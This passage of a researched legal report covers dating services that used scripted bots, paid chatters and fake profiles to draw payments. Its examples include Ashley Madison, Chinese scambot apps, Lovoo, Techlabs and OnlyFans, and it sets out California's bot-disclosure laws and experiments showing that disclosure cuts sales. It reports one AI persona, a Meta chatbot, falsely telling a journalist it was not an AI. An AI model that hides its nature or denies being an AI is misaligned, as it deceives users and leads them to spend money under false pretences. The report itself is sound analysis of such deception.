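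Given such records, an operator could hardly invoke Section 230. Real women supplied some of the photographs, but Avid's staff assembled the new identities and its software sent the messages.

### One count in five

The FTC filed its complaint and a settlement on 14 December 2016. Four of the five counts concerned data security and deletion. The FTC alleged that Avid had falsely claimed to protect its network, had displayed a "Trusted Security Award" it had never received, and had kept the data of customers who paid $19 for a "Full Delete". It also alleged that the weak security was itself an unfair practice.

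Only the second count dealt with fake profiles. It alleged that Avid had misrepresented messages as coming "from actual women interested in communicating with those members", and it covered the period up to April 2013. The FTC said that Avid stopped using engagers in the US 16 months later, but it gave no reason for ending the count in April 2013.

In the FTC's (2016) announcement, too, the agency's chairwoman, Edith Ramirez, spoke about the breach and better data security, and it was Vermont's attorney general, William Sorrell, who condemned the fake profiles. Newitz (2024), by contrast, argued in *This changes everything* that the scandal was mainly about the bots, not infidelity, and connected it with the AI-generated nonsense now on social media.

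The settlement barred Avid from repeating the alleged misrepresentations and required a comprehensive security programme with outside assessments. Avid neither admitted nor denied the allegations, according to Fortune (2016). As with JDI, no court decided whether the messages were deceptive. This time the fake profiles were also a minor part of the settlement, so other dating services could learn more from it about storing passwords than about labelling bots.

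### Nine cents a user

The order imposed a judgment of $8.75 million but suspended the rest once Avid paid the FTC $828,500. Avid paid the same amount to 13 states and the District of Columbia, for a total of $1,657,000. That is about 9 cents for each of the 19 million American profiles, or $1.18 for each of the 1.4 million Americans who had paid for services since 2002. The site earned an estimated $47.4 million in the US in 2015, so the total was less than 13 days' revenue at that rate.

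The payment settled all five counts together, so there is no way to tell how much of it was for the fake profiles. Full Delete alone brought in $2,388,566 from American customers between December 2012 and December 2015. The payment was too small to refund those fees, let alone the credits men spent on engagers.

The figure was low because of Avid's finances. According to the *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Preliminary Approval* (2017), filed by customers' lawyers in a private case, the full amount negotiated with the FTC and the states was $17.5 million. The authorities suspended most of it based on sworn financial statements from September and October 2016, and the suspended part would become due if those statements proved false.

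That July, Avid's executives had told Reuters that they expected revenue of about $80 million for the year and operating margins of 35 to 40 per cent, and that they had roughly $50 million to spend on acquisitions or partnerships. The breach had left the company facing large legal bills, and a lender that will fund an acquisition may not fund a fine. But it is hard to see from the public figures why $1.66 million was the most Avid could pay.

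### The private class action

Christopher Russell, a bar owner in Maryland who was going through a divorce, joined Ashley Madison after seeing an advertisement. Kushner (2016) writes in *Scammers and Spammers* that Russell thought the site looked like "a very active community". Russell spent $100 to keep talking to women on the site, some of whom he later suspected were bots. Top Class Actions, a news site about consumer lawsuits, described his suit as the first class action over the bots. Most other customers who sued complained about the data breach, and a federal panel sent all the cases to Judge John Ross in Missouri.

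Russell's suit had grown out of Newitz's reporting, but on 29 April 2016, as Pillsbury's *Ashley Madison Update* explains, Ross barred the plaintiffs from using the leaked documents, or news reports that quoted them, to draft their joint complaint. He held that letting plaintiffs benefit from the hackers' work would taint the proceedings. They could still ask Avid for the same records through discovery, in which each side must hand over evidence. The FTC did not face this obstacle because it can demand a company's records before it sues. Its count of 28,417 engagers does not appear in Newitz's articles, which suggests that it had its own figures.

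Discovery on the bots made little progress. Citing a clause in its terms and conditions, Avid asked Ross to send every customer to individual arbitration, which would have ended the class action. It also argued that the same terms had disclosed the engagers. Newitz's first article had quoted a clause saying that some people used the site for "amusement" and did not want to meet anyone. But a reader would assume that clause referred to people, not to programs that Avid ran. The plaintiffs' lawyers thought they could answer these arguments but told the court that success was far from certain.

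The parties settled before Ross ruled on arbitration. In November 2017 he approved an $11.2 million fund, with no admission of wrongdoing, in the US District Court for the Eastern District of Missouri's *Order Granting Final Approval of Settlement*. He accepted the sum partly because Avid had told the FTC it could afford no more than $1.657 million, about a seventh of the fund. The larger payment does not prove that Avid had misled the FTC, because an insurer or a lender may have supplied the difference.

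Customers could claim for several kinds of loss:

- up to $500 for credits spent on engagers
- $19 for each Full Delete, up to $500
- up to $2,000 for other losses from the breach, such as identity theft
- up to $500 for the exposure of their personal information, if money remained after the other claims

The US District Court for the Eastern District of Missouri's *Notice of Class Action Settlement* (2017) set an unusually easy test for men who claimed for money spent on engagers. They needed reasonable documentation of what they had spent and a "good faith belief" that they had spent it on bots. They did not have to identify a fake profile or prove that a particular message had made them pay, the problem that had defeated the class in *Badella*. Avid could probably have used its records to identify many of the engagers these men had written to, but under this test neither side had to check.

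By 18 October 2017, with 11 weeks left to apply, the administrator had received only 2,522 claims of all kinds, fewer than two for every thousand Americans who had paid the site. Many members had registered with false names or addresses, and a letter about Ashley Madison could cause further harm if a spouse opened it. The lawyers therefore advertised the settlement through web banners and in *People* and *Sports Illustrated*. Ross had earlier required the named plaintiffs to sue under their real names, and 18 people, including Russell, each received $5,000 for doing so.

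The plaintiffs' lawyers received $3.73 million plus about $78,000 in costs, which left roughly $7.3 million before the cost of running the settlement. If all 2,522 claimants had received the maximum for engagers, those payments would have used only $1.26 million of that. The money left after claims were paid went to eight charities, most concerned with privacy, consumer rights or the internet.

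## Scripted bots and paid writers around the world, 2016–2026

In August 2017, police in the southern Chinese province of Guangdong began investigating an app they suspected of charging for pornographic videos that did not exist. The inquiry led them to dating apps. By January 2018, they had closed apps linked to 21 companies and arrested more than 600 suspects across 13 provinces, according to Allen's BBC report, *Chinese dating apps closed after women revealed to be robots*. Technical staff at at least one of the companies had created "sexy girl" accounts and written programs that sent greetings and compliments from them to new users. The accounts then asked for gifts or got users to spend money in other ways.

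The police put the total taken at one billion yuan, or about $154 million, but the number of victims is uncertain. Allen reported tens of thousands, while *Chinese dating apps shut after 'sexy girl' chats*, another news story, reported hundreds of thousands. It also said that some apps asked for a "VIP charge" of 200 yuan and that one app had taken 340 million yuan from more than a million users. If there were only 50,000 victims in total, they lost an average of 20,000 yuan each, or a hundred VIP charges. Users of the single app lost about 340 yuan each, which is much closer to what the apps charged, so the highest count is the most plausible. All these figures come from police statements quoted in Chinese newspapers, not from a trial.

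### Counting the apps

Hu and colleagues collected the apps for *Dating with Scambots* between April and August 2017, just as the Guangdong inquiry was starting. They downloaded about 2.5 million Android apps from Google Play and nine other app markets, and narrowed them down in four steps:

1. They searched names and descriptions for phrases such as "local single" and "find girl", in English and Chinese, which left 61,133 apps.
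2. They kept the 23,546 that could take payments.
3. They grouped apps that were near-copies of each other in both code and resources, which gave 226 clusters.
4. They installed up to three apps from each cluster, registered, and waited to see whether strangers wrote at once, gave irrelevant answers and led them to a payment gate.

The 22 clusters that failed the last test contained 967 apps. Google Play carried seven of them, and the market run by the Chinese search company Baidu carried 673. The method would have counted an honest app as fraudulent if it was built on the same code as a fraudulent one. It would also have missed any fraudulent app with no near-copies, because the third step removed such apps.

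These apps seem to have had far fewer developers than publishers. In the largest family, Hu and colleagues found 496 apps published by 113 companies but signed with only 48 developers' keys, so whoever wrote a bot's messages may not be the one who received the money. The company counts for all 22 families add up to 258, though this total includes a company twice if it published apps from two families. Some people were the legal representatives of several companies, so if an app market removed one company's apps after complaints, the same person's other companies could keep selling theirs.

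Checking the reviews first would not have helped users much either. The researchers treated reviewers as fake if they had posted a review of at least five words that exactly matched another user's. By that measure, about 1.05 million of the 1.2 million reviews were fake, and nearly all of those gave five stars. Almost all of the 44,752 negative reviews were complaints about being tricked into buying the premium service, which usually cost $5 to $15.

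To estimate revenue, the study's team assumed that 1 to 10 per cent of downloads led to a payment. They based this range on press reports about fraudulent dating apps, including a Chinese police case from early 2018, so the estimate does not independently confirm the police figures.

### Lovoo

German police had used criminal law against a dating app more than a year before the Guangdong inquiry. The app, Dresden-based Lovoo, had 36 million users and was free, but charged for extras such as "Top Chat". In September 2015 the computer magazine *c't* said it had seen documents showing that the company had been creating fake female profiles for at least two years. According to The Local's *Dating app 'tricks users with fake profiles'* (2015), the tabloid *Bild* put the extra profit at a million euros a year.

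On 8 June 2016, about 200 police officers and prosecution staff searched 16 homes and offices and arrested two people. The state police, Landeskriminalamt Sachsen, announced the raid in *Festnahmen und Durchsuchungen bei "Kennlern-Agentur"* (2016) without naming the company. They said they suspected three managing directors and nine employees of commercial fraud for setting up fake profiles that led members, mostly men, to use the paid functions. They also said they did not intend to shut the service down.

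The case ended four months later without a verdict, when Lovoo agreed to pay €1.2 million and the authorities dropped the proceedings against its staff (Edmunds, *LOVOO Pay €1.2m Fine To End Legal Proceedings Following Police Raid*). The company said the accused had accepted this to "avert the burden" of a continuing investigation. A large part of the money was to go to non-profit organisations in Saxony rather than to the men who had paid for chats. The allegations covered 2013 and 2014, so if *Bild* was right about the profit, Lovoo paid about 60 per cent of what it had gained.

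In the raid, investigators seized the company's computers, phones and storage devices, which a subscriber suing on his own could never have done. But because the case was settled, the public learned little of what was on them. In its closing statement, Lovoo referred to the "challenging fight against fake profiles and spam faced by our company", which suggested that outsiders had been the whole problem. It also promised to publish a quarterly report on fakes and spam.

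### Terms that admit the fakes

Many other services in the German market admitted to inventing people, but only in their terms and conditions. Verbraucherzentrale Baden-Württemberg (2017), a regional consumer agency, checked the terms of 19 companies that had each drawn more than one complaint. It listed the portals that stated in their terms that they created profiles themselves and used *Animateure*, a word that normally means entertainers at holiday resorts. Affaire.com admitted to inventing profiles in the fifth paragraph of section VI of its terms.

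Baumer and Langenohl (2020), in *Textstellen in AGB, die auf fiktive Profile hinweisen*, collected clauses in terms and conditions that point to fictitious profiles, for the German consumer agencies' market-monitoring project. The services called their writers animators, controllers or moderators, or described the site as a "moderated service". In one clause, the provider stated that it used animators to make the site attractive, that this was usual on flirting portals, and that it did not mark them separately in the system.

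That clause helps users even less than JDI Dating's tiny symbol did, because a member who finds it learns that some of the people writing to him are invented, but not which ones. The word "moderated" is more misleading still, since most people think a moderator removes abusive posts. All of this would fall far short of the clear and conspicuous disclosure that the JDI order required.

In other trades, German courts have found criminal deception in offers made to look like invoices and in websites that hid the price of a subscription, even though a careful reader could have discovered the truth. They have not been very receptive to the kind of argument an operator could make here, that its customers had agreed to the terms and got the service described in them.

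Qurium (2025), a Swedish non-profit that investigates online attacks and fraud, found that dating sites run by Meet Us Media, a Cyprus company, had recently added a statement to their terms that the company operated fake profiles to enhance the user experience. Qurium thought this contradicted the sites' advertising. By then, Qurium had linked more than 100 web domains to the business behind the sites.

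### Hiring people to write

According to Qurium, Meet Us Media belongs to a Cyprus-based group whose recruitment company, VDesk, hires freelancers as "customer service representatives". The freelancers, known in the trade as chatters, use a program called Ziimaxx to run fake profiles and answer customers under managers' supervision. Their job is to keep customers paying for messages, which the job title hides from applicants and outsiders.

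Customers usually pay in coins, which makes it hard to track what a conversation costs. The federation of German consumer organisations, vzbv (2020), found that coin buyers were not told the price of particular services. It calculated that a €9.99 package bought two and a half to four minutes of live webcam chat, or €2.50 to €4 a minute. The cost of text chats with a paid writer is also hard to track.

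The companies that find customers are often separate from the ones that talk to them. In the chain Qurium describes, an affiliate advertises on social media or through spam and earns a commission for each person who clicks. A routing service then sends that person to a dating site suited to their country and language, and another company may take the payment. Each company can say that it doesn't know what the others do.

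This structure also makes it easy for a discredited business to carry on. Cupid plc, a dating company founded in Edinburgh and listed on the London stock market, sold its dating sites after journalists and former staff said in 2013 that its employees ran fake profiles. In 2025 Qurium traced 470 active domains to the network infrastructure Cupid had used, with more than twenty companies collecting payments, and concluded that the same business had continued under new names. The shared servers and software are good evidence that the technology survived, but weaker evidence of who owns the sites now. Qurium said only that people linked to Cupid's founder "may" have controlled the successor company.

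Some services use real faces. In July 2026 the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) published an investigation of the Social Discovery Group, a Russian-owned business whose dating sites charge for each action. *Inside the Matrix* (Shiel, 2026) reported that models, influencers and "engagement quotas" drove the group's profits. The investigation began with an anonymous email from a "concerned victim" in October 2025, and ICIJ later found people with similar stories in Norway, Portugal, Britain, the United States, Australia and Brazil.

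One of them, Maria, a divorced mother of two in Cyprus, spent nearly two years on the group's site AmoLatina writing to "Dan", supposedly a Brazilian living in Argentina. He called her his soulmate and promised they would be together forever. She paid each time she answered a message, clicked on a photograph or opened a video. After she discovered the relationship was fake and ended it, the profiles of two other models drew her in again. ICIJ found that such profiles used the site for free while keeping paying customers engaged.

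Most of the fakes in earlier cases were women invented for men, but ICIJ's report focused on female customers. Many of them said advertising had persuaded them that the site was safe and its members verified. Their accounts are strong evidence of what they were promised and what they paid, but a customer can't know who wrote the letters she received. Even if the photographs and videos show a real man, he may have only supplied them while someone else wrote the letters.

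### Quotas in a Korean office

Techlabs, which ran the South Korean dating apps Amanda and NeorangNarang, had its own employees write as fake users. The two apps had once had as many as 10 million members between them, but they were losing users and had too few women. Between October 2021 and April 2022, the company created about 270 fake female accounts. It took the photographs from members of another dating app it ran in Taiwan and made up the women's ages, heights, home regions and education.

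Staff used the accounts for what the company called "male user care". Asia Economy's *Was It Really a Woman Who Liked Me?* gives the Korea Fair Trade Commission's figures. The accounts viewed the profiles of, or showed interest in, 1,137 men on Amanda and 64,768 on NeorangNarang, and the apps notified each man at once. The fake women also wrote 982 posts and 4,990 comments on Amanda's anonymous message board. Employees had quotas for this work. Some of the employees were men, according to Financial News' *The Woman Who Sent 'Likes'* (2025). Men had to spend "ribbons" or "hearts", which the apps sold for money, to respond with a friend request or look at a profile.

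The commission treated this as deception that had led men to buy the in-app currencies. In May 2025 it fined Techlabs 52 million won (about $38,000) and ordered it to tell users about the penalty. The fine came to less than 800 won, or under 60 US cents, for each man the accounts had approached. The evidence was unusually complete because the quotas showed that the company had planned the contacts and the activity counts showed how many men received them.

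The country's privacy regulator had already fined Techlabs more than four times as much, about 220 million won, in September 2024 for misusing the women's photographs in 276 fake accounts, according to The Korea Times' *Dating app operator fined for creating fake accounts with users' photos* (2024). An earlier, smaller penalty had evidently not deterred the company. In September 2020, before Techlabs created any of the fake accounts, the Fair Trade Commission fined it and five other dating-app operators a total of 33 million won for misleading advertising, as Joo reported in *Dating App That Advertised Using 'Non-Member Models' Without Disclosure*.

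### The chatters on OnlyFans

On OnlyFans, the woman in the profile is usually real, which makes the legal question harder. Performers, called creators on the site, sell subscriptions, videos and private messages to fans. Some hire agencies to run their accounts, and the agencies hire chatters to write to fans in the creator's name. OnlyFans runs the service but does not control these accounts, so they are not operator-run personas. Fans have still tried to hold the company responsible because it advertised direct contact with creators.

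The agencies were the first to be sued. A complaint filed against Unruly Agency in November 2021 alleged that it had tricked fans into revealing their "deepest and innermost personal secrets", according to Court Watch's *OnlyFans Sued After Two Guys Realized They Might Not Actually Be Talking*. Subscribers in California later sued both the agencies and the company behind OnlyFans in *N.Z. v. Fenix International*.

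No court has tested their complaint's description of the work. According to the summary of the complaint in *contract, 230, and lack of specificity defeat "chat scam" claims against OnlyFans* (Tushnet, 2026), agencies gave chatters scripts like those used in telemarketing, designed to get as much money as possible from each fan. A team of chatters could share one account through customer-management software that recorded each fan's conversations, personal details, preferences and video requests, so a chatter starting a shift could read the record and carry on as the same woman. The plaintiffs argued that OnlyFans could have detected this from the number of logins to one account from different places, and that it did nothing because chatters increased its revenue.

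OnlyFans first tried to move the dispute abroad, since its terms of service require users to bring claims in English courts. In April 2025 Judge Fred Slaughter refused to enforce that clause against California residents because it would "substantially diminish" their right to bring a class action, as Bloomberg Law's *OnlyFans Must Defend Against False Ad Class Action in California* (2025) reported. Five months later a federal court in Illinois enforced the clause against another group of subscribers, requiring them to sue in England, according to Bloomberg Law's *OnlyFans Sheds Suit Over Direct Message Feature on Forum Grounds* (2025).

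Slaughter dismissed the California complaint in December 2025 but let the plaintiffs rewrite it. He also fined their lawyers $13,000 over briefs containing fake citations from ChatGPT (Goldman 2025, *OnlyFans Defeats “Chatter Scam” Claim*). The amended complaint led to a longer ruling on 19 May 2026.

Slaughter interpreted Section 230 much as Judge Whyte had in *Anthony v. Yahoo!* twenty years earlier. The statute protected OnlyFans from claims that it had carried the chatters' messages or failed to police them, but not from claims over its own statements that fans could chat "1 on 1" with creators and build "authentic" connections.

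The plaintiffs then lost most of their claims on other grounds. The subscription page offered a "direct message with this user", but the terms of service said they were the entire agreement, so Slaughter held that the offer was not part of the contract. He also found that OnlyFans had disclosed the use of third parties, and that the plaintiffs had not specified which false statements each had seen and relied on, according to internetcases' *OnlyFans “chatter” fraud case survives in part* (2026). Anthony had got past this stage by listing 23 suspicious profiles, but a fan who received fluent, personal messages from a chatter has much less to list.

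Slaughter dismissed the fraud and racketeering claims for good. He allowed the plaintiffs to try again with two contract theories against OnlyFans and an unfair-competition claim against the agencies.

One claim against the agencies, under the Video Privacy Protection Act, survived as it stood. The act forbids video providers to knowingly disclose what an identifiable customer has watched. Fans had sent their full names and photographs of their faces in what they believed were private chats. The agencies allegedly gave chatters access to these, along with a record of the videos each fan had requested or viewed. The fans can win this claim without proving that they would have stopped paying had they known who was writing. As in the Techlabs case, privacy rules have so far been more useful than rules against deception.

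### Does a human writer make it less deceptive?

A paid writer is in one respect more honest than a scripted bot, because a person reads the customer's message and answers it. If a service openly sold conversation with a fictional character, as a telephone sex line does, customers could not fairly complain about the invented name. The "moderated" services could argue that they sell the same thing.

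A dating site sells the chance to meet someone, and an invented woman offers none, whether a program or a freelancer writes her messages. Either way, the site misleads the customer by claiming that the woman in the photograph is interested in him. The JDI order's ban on misrepresenting who sent a message likewise applied to both programs and freelancers. The decision not to label the animators suggests that the operators expected customers to pay less for conversations they knew to be fictional.

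OnlyFans is a less clear case. The creator exists, has agreed to the arrangement and supplies the photographs and videos, and most fans presumably don't expect to meet her. The chatter fakes her personal attention. Some fans may care little about that, which makes it harder to show that the deception was material for all of them. It is easier to show for someone who paid by the message specifically to talk to her.

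The main difference between a paid writer and a scripted bot is that the writer's deception can do more harm. Customers can soon tell that a scripted bot is not a person, but a writer can answer a customer's doubts, remember his children's names and keep him paying for two years. If he asks whether the woman in the profile is real, the writer can say yes, stating outright a lie that the profile only implied. He may also tell her things he would not knowingly tell a stranger, and the next writer on the shift can read them.

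Human writers are also harder for outsiders to detect, because a good one leaves none of the traces that reveal a script. A law that only requires software to identify itself would not cover these writers, and a freelancer writing as an invented woman can truthfully deny being a bot.

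## California's bot law and what disclosure does to sales, from 2018

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1001* (2018), usually called SB 1001, took effect on 1 July 2019 and forbids some bots from passing as people when they try to sell something or win a vote. According to ABTL (2019), an association of business trial lawyers, legislators were worried about bots that used deception to influence elections or commerce. Dating sites were not their main concern. A Senate analysis from August 2018 noted that Russian agents had posted more than 131,000 messages on Twitter and reached 126 million Facebook users.

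### What a prosecutor has to show

An operator breaks the law only if it meets every one of these conditions:

1. It uses a bot, meaning an automated online account whose actions or posts are all, or substantially all, "not the result of a person".
2. The bot communicates online with someone in California. "Online" covers public-facing websites and apps, so an ordinary phone call falls outside the law.
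3. The operator intends to mislead that person about the bot's artificial identity.
4. It does so to knowingly deceive the person about the content of the communication.
5. Its aim is to encourage a purchase or sale, or to influence a vote.

SB 1001's condition about content is easy to overlook. If a furniture shop's chatbot calls itself Emma and describes a mattress accurately, the shop has misled the customer about who is writing, but arguably not about the content of the messages. If so, the shop has not broken the law.

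The law defines "person" to include corporations, so an operator could argue that its bot's messages are the result of a person, namely the company. A court would probably reject that argument, because accepting it would leave almost no bots for the law to cover.

The law also defines an "online platform" as a site with at least 10 million American visitors or users a month, but smaller sites still have to comply. The definition affects only a clause under which "service providers of online platforms", such as web hosts, have no duty. One campaign group later described that clause as exempting the platforms themselves. A very large dating service might make the same argument, though the wording better describes a company that serves a platform than a platform that runs its own bots.

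An operator can avoid liability by disclosing that the bot is a bot. The disclosure must be clear, conspicuous and reasonably designed to inform the people the bot talks to. JDI Dating's tiny "v" inside a "C" would surely fail that standard. But SB 1001 does not say when the disclosure must come, and it does not expressly require a bot to answer truthfully if someone asks whether it is one. The second gap became visible when Meta released chatbots with celebrities' faces. Each chat carried a notice that AI generated the messages, yet when the magazine *WIRED* asked a character called Max whether he was an AI, the bot replied, "I'm the real deal, baby!" The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 410* (2025), an analysis of a bill to strengthen the law, quoted the exchange.

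### A dating bot and a paid writer

JDI's scripted bots fit SB 1001 well, although JDI ran them before the law existed. Software sent the messages, which falsely claimed romantic interest and led to a paywall. A prosecutor would still have to prove the operator's intent. Internal emails like Ashley Madison's would easily prove it, but a subscriber's screenshots might not.

California's bot law does not cover a paid writer who sends the same messages as a bot, because a person produces the account's posts. Most difficult cases mix software with human work.

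| Who writes to the user | Does SB 1001 treat the account as a bot? |
|---|---|
| Nobody (a static invented profile) | Probably not, because no software communicates with the user |
| Scripted bot | Yes |
| AI persona | Yes, if software sends all or nearly all of the messages |
| Scripted bot first, then a paid writer | Only if the software's share counts as "substantially all" |
| Paid writer who sends a language model's drafts | Unclear, because a person sends every message but may compose none |
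| Paid writer working alone | No |

An operator could exploit the unclear cases cheaply by paying one person to approve AI drafts for hundreds of accounts. SB 1001 leaves other laws in place, so California could still pursue that operator, or one that pays people to write the messages, under its general rules against unfair competition and false advertising. Those rules, like the FTC's deception test, do not depend on whether a program or a person wrote the message.

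### Who enforces it

SB 1001 contains no penalty and names no enforcer. *I Am Robot* (2019), a client note from the law firm Perkins Coie, concluded that users could not sue under the law themselves. In the firm's reading, the state's attorney general could enforce it through California's Unfair Competition Law, with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. The Senate committee's 2025 analysis mentions no case brought under SB 1001, though such an analysis would not necessarily list one.

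The $2,500 penalty could deter an operator if prosecutors sought it. In the invented example in the first section, a scripted bot earned the operator 79 cents per free user. If a court imposed the full $2,500 for each deceived user, penalties for about one in 3,200 free users would cancel that gain. The law's weakness is that operators may not be caught, since a prosecutor has to find the bot, prove the intent behind it and decide that a dating site is worth the office's time.

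### The free-speech objection

The first version of SB 1001 was broader. It would have banned misleading, undisclosed bots whether or not they sold anything or sought votes, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1001* (2018). Online platforms would have had to let users report such bots, respond quickly and send the attorney general regular reports.

EFF objected that the bill as introduced would become a tool for censorship, threaten anonymity online and lead platforms to take down lawful human speech. A platform cannot always tell a bot from a person who keeps repeating the same opinions, and it may remove both if it is under pressure to respond quickly. Legislators removed the provision that EFF opposed, and the group welcomed the final law.

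The argument resumed in 2025 over AB 410, a bill that would have required bots to identify themselves whatever their purpose. EFF wrote that a rule covering harmless bots served no significant interest and violated the First Amendment's protection of speech. It pointed out that some chatbots only deliver answers that people wrote in advance, and that people also program the more sophisticated ones.

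The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called both claims debatable in *AB 410* (2025). It accepted that a program following fixed rules can carry its programmer's protected speech, but argued that a language model's output has a weaker link to any human speaker because its programmers do not choose its words. This argument drew on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's concurrence in *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 Supreme Court case about social media. The committee also noted that courts routinely uphold disclosure rules and review them less strictly than bans. The bill let a bot talk about anything as long as it disclosed that it was a bot.

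Under the committee's distinction, even a crude scripted bot on a dating site has a better claim to be somebody's speech than a language model has, because a person writes every line of its messages. A fake persona run by the site's operator is still unlikely to be constitutionally protected, because the First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial speech. Oakland Privacy, which opposed AB 410 partly to defend anonymous speech, praised the 2018 law for covering only deception for money or votes. EFF's objection, which is strongest against a rule for all bots, is weak against one limited to bots that deceive people into paying.

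### Attempts to go further

AB 410 would have dropped the need to prove intent. It would have required a bot to identify itself in its first message and answer truthfully when asked, and let public prosecutors seek $1,000 per violation. The Assembly passed it 77 to 2, and Microsoft supported it. But a Senate committee held it back on 29 August 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA AB410* (2025). The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1609* (2026) still restated the 2018 prohibition as existing law in June 2026.

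The bill would have left some gaps for dating services. Amendments had limited it to bots that communicate autonomously, so it might not have covered a paid writer who approved AI drafts. By July 2025 it also defined a bot as an account whose posts were substantially all the output of generative AI. JDI's prewritten messages would not have met that definition, though they fit the 2018 law's.

California passed a rule without an intent test in September 2026. The text, given in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026), forbids large businesses to present a customer service chatbot as human and requires them to say that it is artificial if a reasonable person is likely to be misled. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained in *AB 1609* (2026) that such chatbots can deceive customers whether or not the business means them to. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000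 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one. The law should take effect on 1 January 2027.

The customer service law will do little about fake profiles on dating sites. It covers only businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue, while Ashley Madison's owner expected about $80 million in 2016. Winks sent from a fake profile are also hard to describe as customer service. The law excludes services, or parts of them, that people can use free with the option of paying later, and most of the dating sites in these cases worked that way. A separate California law on companion chatbots has its own disclosure rule.

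### The sales calls of 2019

Two months after SB 1001 took effect, the question of what disclosure costs a seller had a number attached to it.

*Machines vs. Humans* (Luo, Tong and colleagues, 2019) reported a field experiment that randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial services company to receive a tightly structured sales call from either a voice chatbot or a human worker.

They also varied whether and when customers learned that they were speaking to a bot. According to *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times*, an announcement from the publisher, INFORMS, some customers never learned this. Others learned it at the start of the conversation, after the conversation, or only after they had bought something.

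When the bot did not disclose that it was a bot, it sold as well as proficient workers and about four times as well as inexperienced ones. Disclosure at the start cut purchases by more than 79.7 per cent, so a bot that had sold to 10 customers in 100 would now sell to about two. These results imply that the disclosed bot made roughly four-fifths as many sales as an inexperienced worker.

Customers who knew they were talking to a machine were curt, and their calls were much shorter. They thought the bot less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although it was just as competent as the one other customers took for a person. Luo and colleagues attributed the fall in sales to a prejudice against machines. They ruled out unanswered calls and hang-ups as explanations. The fall was smaller among customers who already had experience with AI, and when the disclosure came late.

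### What the fall in sales measures

The FTC can often presume that a fact is material under its deception test, but here an experiment measured how much the fact mattered to customers. They were randomly assigned to hear the disclosure or not, so the difference in purchases shows its effect. Arguing that the customers were prejudiced doesn't help a seller, because information is material under the test if it affects their choice, even if it shouldn't.

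The case that disclosure matters to customers is even stronger for a dating persona. A financial product is the same whoever sells it, yet most of the customers lost interest when they learned that the seller was a bot. On a dating site, if the profile is a bot, there is no one to meet. The comparison is limited, because people who get an unexpected sales call may simply dislike automated calls, while dating-site users have asked to hear from strangers. This evidence also shows only an average effect, so it could help prove that a fake message was material but would not identify which men relied on one, the problem that stopped the class action in *Badella*.

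The same number shows why an operator would want to stay silent. *Chatbots can help improve sales* (2020), from the Fox School of Business at Luo's university, drew the commercial lesson in its headline and added the condition that the seller doesn't reveal the chatbot. If disclosure removed 80 per cent of the extra conversions in the first section's example, the operator would still gain, but only 15 cents per free user instead of 79.

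The result for late disclosure matters because SB 1001 doesn't specify when an operator must disclose a bot. An operator that does so after the sale loses few customers and could claim to have made the disclosure. A prosecutor could argue that a notice after payment comes too late to be reasonably designed to inform customers, but AB 410 would have settled the question by requiring the notice in the first message. SB 1001 would not have covered these calls anyway, because they took place by telephone and the sales pitch may have been accurate.

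### Later experiments

A second large field experiment found a much smaller effect. In *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, Xu, Dai and Yan (2026) randomly assigned 11,000 drivers on YunYou Freight, a Chinese truck-sharing platform, to different versions of a call from a voice bot. When the bot identified itself at the start, the probability that a driver responded fell by about 11 per cent. Making the bot sound more human, for example with interjections, raised it.

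Luo and colleagues measured purchases, while Xu and colleagues measured responses, which took drivers little effort. The drivers also already used the platform, and a call about freight could bring them work. The two figures therefore do not show a decline from 80 to 11 per cent. Despite its publication date, Xu and colleagues' study did not test current AI, because the platform had already adopted the researchers' changes by December 2022.

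Newer experiments use much better bots but measure other effects. *Selling in the Wild* (2026) tested Javo, a sales agent trained on 4.6 million commercial conversations. Across 85 shopping sites, Javo raised revenue per visitor by 10 per cent compared with having no agent. It also performed about as well as human sales staff, in a trial designed to rule out a shortfall of more than 7 per cent, and cost 1.8 per cent as much per conversation. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of telling visitors that the agent is a bot. The cost figure matters to dating operators because, if the same ratio held for paid writers, the ten-cent message in the first section's example would cost less than a fifth of a cent, far below the break-even price of 8 cents.

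*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) describes a shopping experiment in which 61.2 per cent of participants chose a sponsored product after a chatbot tried to persuade them, compared with about 22 per cent when sponsored products merely appeared in search results. More than half still chose one when the researchers had warned them that the chatbot would promote certain products. This suggests that a warning does not always prevent a sale, although this one disclosed the bot's motives rather than its identity as a bot. The persuasion did not significantly change how many participants kept their chosen product instead of taking cash.

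*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) compared two disclosures in conversations about public policy, an AI label and a notice that the chatbot intended to persuade. The notice reduced persuasion. Few people learned anything from the AI label, because 98 per cent of those who saw no label already knew they were talking to a chatbot. A label can only cause a fall in sales like the one in 2019 if people would otherwise have believed they were talking to a person, as users of a dating site do.

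In the same experiment, 29.5 per cent of the 509 people who got no label later said they had seen one. If an operator surveyed its customers to show that they had noticed its disclosure, a similar share could wrongly say yes even if it had disclosed nothing.

### Has the penalty shrunk?

These experiments don't show whether disclosure would still hurt sales as much, because none of them repeats the 2019 sales calls with a language model. There are reasons to expect a smaller penalty in ordinary sales. Experience with AI softened the effect in 2019, and many more people have that experience now. Customers also thought the disclosed bot lacked knowledge, among other things, and a bot that answers difficult questions well should seem more knowledgeable.

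Those reasons don't apply well to dating sites. A man who joined one to meet someone has little reason to pay for a reply once he knows that nobody wrote to him, however good the message was.

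## Match, NGL and Sendit: who wrote the fake message, 2019–2026

California's bot law covers messages from an operator's own software, but a dating service can also profit from fake messages it had no part in writing. In September 2019 the FTC sued Match Group, the owner of Match.com, Tinder and OkCupid, for using messages from suspected scammers to sell subscriptions to Match.com. A judge dismissed that part of the case. The FTC's later cases against NGL and Sendit, two apps for anonymous questions, were over fake messages the companies wrote themselves.

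### How a scammer's message sold a subscription

Anyone could create a free profile on Match.com, but free users could not read personal messages or see who had liked them. According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Relief* (2019), whenever someone contacted a free user, the site automatically emailed her an advertisement for a subscription. One read, "You caught his eye and now he's expressed interest in you".

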